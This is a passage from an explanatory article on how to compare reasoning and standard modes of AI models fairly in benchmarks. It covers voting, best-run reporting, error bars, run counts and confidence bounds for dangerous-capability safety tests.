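| Grok 3 mini, reasoning | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.6% | not in the comparison |

With voting, Grok 3 scored 6.7 points higher than o3-mini did on single attempts. Voting had added 16 points to Grok 3's score, so o3-mini led by 9.3 points when both were scored on single attempts. An OpenAI employee publicly objected to the comparison.

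xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that OpenAI had published charts of the same kind. Tech Edition (2025) notes that OpenAI's charts had mainly compared its own models. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI had used the two scoring rules to show that a single answer from o3-mini could beat 64 votes from the older o1, so the extra attempts worked against the model it was promoting. In xAI's chart they worked in favor of the new model. xAI did publish its single-attempt scores as well, which is how readers could correct the comparison.

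The corrected ranking is not very secure either. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a 9.3-point lead amounts to fewer than three problems. Others in the dispute objected that matching the number of attempts isn't enough if the computing budgets differ. *Grok 3 Scales Up* describes Grok 3's budget as large but unspecified.

Mixing voted and single-run scores can also distort a comparison between modes of one model. xAI reports that Grok 3 scored 75.4% on GPQA's science questions with reasoning off and 84.6% with it on. In the text of the announcement, only the AIME score is labeled cons@64, so readers can't tell whether the 9.2-point gap on GPQA includes the effect of voting.

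Five days after xAI's announcement, Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet with results for standard mode, extended thinking, and extended thinking combined with parallel sampling. With parallel sampling, Anthropic reported 84.8% on GPQA, using computation equivalent to 256 samples, up to 64,000 thinking tokens and a scoring model to choose the answer. It called this method "parallel test-time compute" and said the released model didn't offer it. The lower score, for extended thinking without parallel sampling, is therefore the one that applies to customers who turned on extended thinking.

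Paper Notes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet* lists the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, as 63.7% without the high-compute procedure and 70.3% with it. The procedure generated several fixes, discarded those that failed existing tests and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. Together, the extra attempts and selection raised the score by 6.6 points.

The 63.7% score is probably an average of at least two runs. Both scores are for 489 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, a subset that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also records for this model. Solving 311 of those tasks would give 63.6% and solving 312 would give 63.8%, so no single run can give 63.7%. The higher score fits 344 solved tasks, which could come from one pass of the whole procedure. But the number of runs behind each score matters much less here than the number of attempts behind each submitted fix.

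The omitted tasks make a smaller difference. If all 11 counted as failures, the scores would be 62.3% and 68.8%.

### Many short answers or one long one

A majority vote of 64 answers costs about 64 times as much as one answer, but a single reasoning answer can also cost many times as much as a standard one. In the earlier price example for Claude Opus 5, one reasoning answer cost as much as nine standard answers, so a buyer might ask whether nine standard answers would do better. Mean accuracy can't show this because it scores each answer separately. The buyer needs a way to choose one of the nine, and the result depends heavily on whether a perfect checker is available.

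At Microsoft Research in 2025, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, compared four conventional models with five reasoning models. They generally asked each question five times and reported both the average and the share of questions with at least one correct answer:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o, average | GPT-4o, at least one of five | Best reasoning model, average |
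|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 48.1% | 74.2% | 77.7% |
| 3SAT (logic puzzles) | 13.0% | 35.1% | 96.1% |

Balachandran and colleagues take the narrow 3.5-point gap on GPQA as a sign that a model able to pick GPT-4o's best answer would nearly match the best reasoning model. But GPQA questions have four options, so five random guesses would include the right answer on $1-0.75^5$, or 76%, of the questions. GPT-4o did slightly worse than that because its five answers often agree. Its score with a perfect checker is therefore poor evidence that it came close to working out the right answers. The logic puzzles are a better test because guessing rarely works on them, and the gap there was 61 points.

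The study also includes a small example of how the number of runs can affect one score but not another. Gemini 2.0 Pro completed only four runs on two of the spatial tests because Google was retiring it. Having one run fewer than models with five lowered its chance of at least one success, but not its expected average.

Balachandran and colleagues then gave GPT-4o up to 256 attempts per question. On easy route-planning problems, where the model must find the shortest tour through a set of points, its score with a perfect checker rose from 42% to 95%, nearly as high as the reasoning model o1's. It barely improved on hard ones. On AIME 2025, its score rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of attempts doubled.

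The route-planning result is closer to what a user could obtain, because a program can measure every valid tour among the 256 and keep the shortest. No such program exists for a competition problem with an unknown answer. The experiment counts only calls, so it doesn't show which approach uses fewer tokens or costs less.

Ma and colleagues compared the two modes more directly, using a single model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They switched reasoning off by starting each reply with a short, finished reasoning segment. With no limit on length, the model used between a half and a fifth as many tokens with reasoning off as with it on. Its accuracy on a single attempt was usually lower with reasoning off, but it caught up when a problem counted as solved if at least one of many attempts succeeded.

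They also limited both modes to a similar number of tokens per answer and compared several ways of choosing one:

| Test and mode | At least one correct | Majority vote | Most confident answer | Confidence-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, reasoning | 73.3% | 43.3% | 40.0% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2024, standard | 77.3% | 46.7% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| AIME 2025, reasoning | 40.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
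| AIME 2025, standard | 53.7% | 33.3% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| AMC 2023, reasoning | 92.5% | 77.5% | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| AMC 2023, standard | 95.0% | 77.5% | 57.5% | 85.0% |

Only the scores in the first column depend on a perfect checker. On AIME 2025, standard mode leads by 13.7 points with the checker but by 3.3 points, or one problem, with a majority vote. If the tester takes the answer in which the model has the most confidence, reasoning mode scores higher on all three tests.

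The length limit favors the standard mode because it cuts off long reasoning. Ma and colleagues forced an immediate final answer when the model reached 3,500 tokens on AIME or 2,400 on AMC, another mathematics competition. With longer limits, a single reasoning answer was usually better than a single standard one.

The strongest results for many short answers come from formal mathematics, where the proof-checking program Lean can reject every invalid proof. With Lean, several standard attempts matched the accuracy of full-length reasoning using a quarter of the tokens. On olympiad problems without a checker, standard answers combined by a confidence-weighted vote scored 55.8% in a ninth of the time, compared with 54.1% for one full-length reasoning answer. But Ma and colleagues measure time by the longest answer, because the attempts run in parallel. The buyer still pays for every attempt,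 so the method saves time but not necessarily money.

Software has checkers too, but an incomplete set of tests can accept a wrong fix. *CodeMonkeys* (2025) describes a system that uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write many candidate fixes for each issue in SWE-bench Verified. For 69.8% of the issues, at least one candidate was correct. To choose one fix to submit, the system runs tests that the model wrote, keeps the top three candidates and then writes more tests to decide among them. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab reports a score of 57.4% with this method, which means the system failed to select a correct fix for roughly one in six of the issues that had one.

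How the system divided its budget mattered less. *CodeMonkeys* found that a few long attempts and many shorter ones often produced at least one correct fix for a similar share of issues.

The 2026 Leipzig results are less favorable to making many standard attempts. Twenty attempts by the ordinary Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by whether any was correct, solved fewer questions than three by Deep Think. If a Deep Think attempt cost about seven times as much as an ordinary one, Deep Think did clearly better for roughly the same total cost. If it cost 20 times as much, three Deep Think attempts would have cost the same as 60 ordinary ones, and a comparison at equal cost could be closer.

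### Publishing the best run

A tester can also raise a score by running the whole benchmark several times and publishing the highest result. This differs from pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. The model did achieve the published score in a single run, but that run scored highest partly because of luck.

If run scores are independent and roughly normal, the best run exceeds the true score on those questions by an average amount that depends on the standard deviation between runs. The last column assumes a standard deviation of 2 points, which is plausible for a 200-question benchmark.

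| Runs | Excess, in standard deviations | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |

In the invented comparison of five standard runs with one reasoning run, publishing the best standard run instead of the average would raise the standard score from 61.2% to about 63.5% and shrink the gap from 6.8 to about 4.5 points. Adding more runs makes the average more precise, but it makes the best score more misleading because that score tends to rise with the number of runs.

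Trae, which makes a coding tool, published ranges for single-attempt scores on SWE-bench Verified. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 52.4% to 55.0% of the issues and o4-mini solved 54.4% to 55.8%. Trae ranks o4-mini higher, but Gemini's best score is above o4-mini's worst, so comparing one run of each could reverse the order.

Choosing the best of several published scores has a similar effect. According to a footnote to xAI's August 2026 table for Grok 4.6, the scores of other companies' models were the best published by those companies or anyone else. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026) found that competitors had the highest score on seven of the ten benchmarks. The rule probably raised the competitors' scores, because a model with more published results has more chances to score high by luck.

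## Is it fair to set one reasoning run beside an average of standard runs?

The comparison can be fair if both scores are mean accuracies, the tester fixed the number of runs in advance and the report gives the uncertainty in the difference between them. Within each mode, a single run has the same expected score as an average of five runs, so the comparison doesn't favor either mode. More reasoning runs would make it more precise, but how much that matters depends on whether someone wants to rank models, choose a setting to deploy or judge whether a model stays below a safety limit.

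People who call this comparison unfair may mean different things. They may want both modes to have the same number of runs, the same spending or equally precise scores, or they may want the same statistic reported for both, with its uncertainty.

### Equal run counts

A rule that both modes get the same number of runs is easy to check and leaves a tester little room to favor one mode. It also keeps statistics such as pass@k and the best run's score comparable, because these tend to rise with the number of attempts. The rule suits public rankings of many models, where readers can't examine why each number of runs was chosen.

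Equal numbers of runs don't guarantee a good comparison. If a tester has five standard runs and one reasoning run, discarding four standard runs to make the counts match would make the estimate of the gap between the modes less precise.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that repeated runs should be required rather than optional. Its researchers, who study AI agents, run each task five times. *QSTRBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about space and time, calls repeats essential for statistical comparison, but its researchers could not afford them for every model. They mark the models that had three runs so readers can see the imbalance.

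Using the same number of runs for every benchmark can also waste money. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* reports an average of four runs on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and of eight runs on the three theory problems of the physics olympiad, so each score comes from 24 solutions. Google made only one attempt at each of 222 programming problems from Codeforces, where eight runs would have taken 1,776 attempts.

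### Equal spending

If a reasoning run costs five times as much as a standard run, then five standard runs cost the same as one reasoning run. Spending equally on the two modes has no bearing on their merits, and it usually isn't the most precise way to compare them on a given budget, because the best split usually spends more on the costlier mode.

Equal spending per question is more useful to a company that could buy either one reasoning answer or several standard ones. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared eight attempts by the standard version of Qwen3-30B-A3B with one attempt by its reasoning version on three sets of programming problems:

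| Benchmark | Accuracy | Time and energy |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | within 0.2 points | standard used about 2.3 times less |
| HumanEval+ | reasoning ahead by 1.3 points | reasoning was 1.64 times faster and used less energy |
| LiveCodeBench | standard ahead by 1.3 points | similar |

Only on LiveCodeBench did eight standard attempts take about as long as one reasoning attempt, and there standard mode did slightly better. With 50 attempts each, the reasoning version led by 12.0 points on the same benchmark, but it took about 6.5 times as long across the tests. The winner therefore depends on whether the two versions are given equal attempts or equal time. They are separate releases with the same architecture, so differences in training may account for part of these results.

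Comparing settings at equal spending is a good way to decide which to deploy if the buyer has a working way to choose among answers, as a programmer with tests does but a patient asking about a symptom doesn't. It is a poor way to set a safety limit, because an attacker may be willing to pay for far more reasoning than an ordinary customer would.

### Equal precision

A mode whose answers vary more needs more runs to produce an equally dependable average. For both averages to have the same run noise, the counts must satisfy

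$$\frac{K_S}{K_R}=\frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_R^2}.$$

*When to Think and When to Look* (2025) found that accuracy on questions about images generally varied less for the reasoning versions of models, which would justify fewer reasoning runs. Using five standard runs for one reasoning run is hard to defend this way, because the standard mode would need five times the run noise of the reasoning mode. Zhou and colleagues measured about 1.5 times for Gemini 2.5 Flash under the detailed prompt. A tester with one reasoning run also can't show that the two averages are equally precise, because run noise can't be estimated from a single run.

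Google applies a similar principle when it averages several trials on smaller benchmarks to reduce variance, according to its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*. Equal precision works best for ranking models with close scores, provided the tester first sets a target for the width of the interval, because two equally imprecise scores would otherwise meet the standard.

Precise scores and repeatable results can still be wrong. When Potamitis and colleagues refined their prompts and the program that reads the answers, the average scores of all ten strategies rose significantly. The confidence intervals were about as wide before the change as after, so their width did not reveal the problem. In *When to Think and When to Look*, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model got one question wrong in all ten attempts, while the standard version answered it correctly with a single token.

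### The same statistic

Whatever the purpose of a comparison, it matters that both sides use the same statistic, because a mismatch introduces bias that more runs can't remove. For the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, Google scored Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on single attempts, while the other results, which it took from MathArena, were best of 32. The mismatch probably worked against Google's model, and Google disclosed it, so readers could allow for it.

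Even when both sides of a comparison use the same statistic, it can be the wrong one for the purpose. GPT-5.2 at high effort scored 78% on one set of questions in *QSTRBench* but got only 67% of them right in all three repeats. A company that plans to automate a task without human review might care more about the 67%. In NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid, but their answers to any one question were more consistent in the table task.

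Mean accuracy is usually the right statistic for ranking models. For a safety limit, the chance of at least one success in many attempts may matter more, because a single success can cause harm.

### The objection that users see one answer

Averaging five runs doesn't give the model extra chances, so it is a reasonable test even though users normally ask a question only once. If 10,000 people each ask the same question once, the share who get a correct answer will be close to $p_i$, the model's probability of answering that question correctly. The evaluation is trying to estimate this probability, which is the expected accuracy of the single answer each user gets. Five runs estimate it from five answers instead of one.

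Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) likewise treats the observed score as an estimate, in this case of the average score over all possible questions of the same kind.

The objection does apply to majority votes and pass@5, because someone who asks once doesn't get five answers to vote among, or a perfect checker to find the correct one.

Mean accuracy also doesn't show whether an individual user can rely on an agent. The Princeton University researchers point out that an agent with a 70% success rate on a task can't do that task reliably. They also distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails different tasks each time. A company can send the tasks the first agent fails to a person, but it can't predict which tasks the second will fail. Telling these agents apart takes repeated runs, so concern for individual users is a reason to run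 a benchmark more than once. The researchers advise against presenting a single run as proof of reliable capability.

### Error bars that mislead

An error bar can make either score look much more certain than it is. The table shows four bars a tester might draw for the invented comparison, in which standard mode averaged 61.2% over five runs of 200 questions and reasoning mode scored 68.0% in a single run. Question noise and run noise are each assumed to account for half of one run's variance.

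| What the bar covers | Standard, five runs | Reasoning, one run |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error, run noise only | ± 1.1 points | ± 2.3 points |
| 95% interval, run noise only | ± 2.1 | ± 4.6 |
| One standard error, both kinds of noise | ± 2.7 | ± 3.3 |
| 95% interval, both kinds of noise | ± 5.2 | ± 6.5 |

A tester who calculates error bars from the spread between runs can draw one only for standard mode, because a single reasoning run has no spread. The reasoning score then looks exact, although it is the less certain of the two. The chart might show 61.2 ± 1.1 for standard mode and 68.0 with no error bar for reasoning, which makes the 6.8-point gap look like six standard errors. The 95% interval for this gap is about ±5 to ±8 points, depending on how evenly reasoning affects the questions, so it may include zero.

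Bars of one standard error cause a different problem, because viewers tend to treat them as nearly certain to cover the true value when the chance is only about 68%. Ian Arawjo, a researcher at the Université de Montréal, argues in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI companies usually plot these bars when they show error bars at all, often without a label. If two equal bars of one standard error just touch, an unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.16, which is weak evidence of a difference. Arawjo notes that if two 95% intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.006. Readers who judge by overlap are therefore too confident with standard-error bars and too cautious with 95% intervals. A confidence interval for the difference between the scores avoids both mistakes.

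Error bars can also leave out question noise. Arawjo quotes a label from Anthropic, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", and objects that it doesn't specify whether the bars show standard errors or confidence intervals. Taken literally, the label also means Anthropic resampled the answers to each problem but kept the same problems, so the bars would cover only run noise. Bars like these are appropriate for a claim about those problems but too narrow for a claim about similar ones. NIST warns that two models' accuracy can differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of such questions.

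Some charts show the range from the lowest run to the highest. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses such a range, based on 5 to 15 runs depending on the model and token budget. A range tends to widen as a tester adds runs, whereas a confidence interval for the average narrows. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the range of ten runs is on average about a third wider than the range of five. A model can therefore look less consistent than another only because the institute ran it more times.

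### Few attempts and a safety limit

Developers and governments test whether models can do dangerous things, such as break into a computer network. One genuine success shows that a model can do the task. Failures only limit how often it is likely to succeed. If its success rate is $p$, the chance of failing $K$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^K$. The 95% upper bound is the success rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

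$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/K}.$$

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

If a model fails a task five times in standard mode and once in reasoning mode, the 95% upper confidence bounds on its success rate are 45% and 95%, respectively. The tester has therefore learned less about reasoning mode, which is usually more capable. For a safety limit, it makes more sense to run most of the attempts in the strongest setting.

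Even a low success rate can matter when someone can keep trying. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 77% chance of failing every attempt in a five-attempt test, so the test would probably miss the capability. An attacker who could make 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

Testing more tasks gives a better estimate of a model's average success rate. If a model fails one attempt at each of 50 tasks drawn at random from a larger set, the upper bound on its average success rate across that set is about 6%. For any one of those tasks, the upper bound based on its single attempt is still 95%.

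In the AI Security Institute's evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had network access. The institute reports the number of attempts for each model and token budget, but not for each reasoning mode. If the true success rate was 30%, a single attempt would fail 70% of the time, and five attempts would all fail 17% of the time.

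Mythos Preview didn't complete a second simulation, but the AI Security Institute cautioned that this didn't necessarily show a lack of skill at that kind of attack. The institute reported that a newer version of the model later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. It also found that performance on these simulations kept improving up to the institute's limit of 100 million tokens. An upper bound from failed attempts therefore applies only to the budget and settings that the tester used.

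High success rates are easier to establish with few runs. In December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that both models had solved the institute's hardest simulation in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Twelve successes in 12 runs give a 95% lower confidence bound of 78% for the success rate.

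GPT-6 Astra had 11 successes before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Leaving out that run gives a lower bound of 76% on its success rate, and counting it as a failure gives 66%. Leaving it out is reasonable if the fault was unrelated to the model, but readers need to know about it.

### What a report should disclose

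*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out good practice agreed by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US and the European Union. It tells testers to report effort settings alongside results, document how many trials they ran and how they combined them, quantify uncertainty and keep full logs. It doesn't ask for equal run counts. It requires identical scoring for comparisons, but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find out the most that each model can do.

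NIST's guidance is voluntary and less settled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, to which the Princeton researchers responded, and invited comments until March 2026. According to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims beyond what a benchmark tested. The Princeton researchers report that it also suggests that testers consider publishing question-level results, but treats the number of trials mainly as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty.

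Reports on reasoning models need a few more details because a model may run out of tokens before it finishes an answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes reporting at least accuracy, average output length, the share of answers that the model completed and the accuracy of those answers. In the earlier example with 12 answers cut off, the last two figures would be 94% and 72.3%. A tester can calculate all four without seeing the hidden reasoning.

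For a comparison of two modes, the full list might look like this:

| Disclose | In the invented comparison | Who recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact settings in each mode | model version, provider, effort, temperature, output limit | International Network |
| Run count for each mode | five and one, and whether the tester fixed them in advance | International Network, for the counts |
| Statistic | mean accuracy, not a vote or the best run | International Network |
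| Treatment of failures | 12 answers cut off and counted as wrong; any reruns | *Beyond Accuracy*, for completion rates |
| Question-level results | all 1,200 scored answers | NIST's draft, as something to consider |
| Paired difference with its interval | a gap of 6.8 points and its 95% interval | Anthropic |
| Cost | price and tokens per run in each mode | *Beyond Accuracy*, for output length |

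Question-level results matter most when the two modes have different numbers of runs. A reader can use them to calculate the paired confidence interval or to check whether the gain comes from a few kinds of question. If they aren't available, the reader has to assume how strongly the two modes' results are correlated. Anthropic found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular benchmarks, and the interval changes noticeably across that range.

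*When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) shows that most of this information takes little space to report. Its index lists the number of items, number of runs, denominator, method for calculating uncertainty and testing software for every result. One entry covers a test of two output formats, each with reasoning on and off. The researchers ran each of the four combinations once on 300 items at temperature 0 and calculated paired intervals by resampling the items. Other comparisons in the paper averaged three runs, and readers can see from the index which ones did.

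Few papers go this far. Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers included any statistical test, and *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* calls the adoption of existing statistical methods uneven. Official documentation rules may not change this soon. The NIST draft *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) makes evaluation results optional in its basic template for describing a model, although more specialized versions can require them.

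Inspect, an open-source testing framework, lets a tester repeat every question by setting a number of "epochs". According to Anthropic, it then correctly calculates the standard error from the average for each question instead of treating repeated answers as independent. That standard error is for one mode's score, so to get an interval for the gap between the two modes, the tester still has to match their results question by question.
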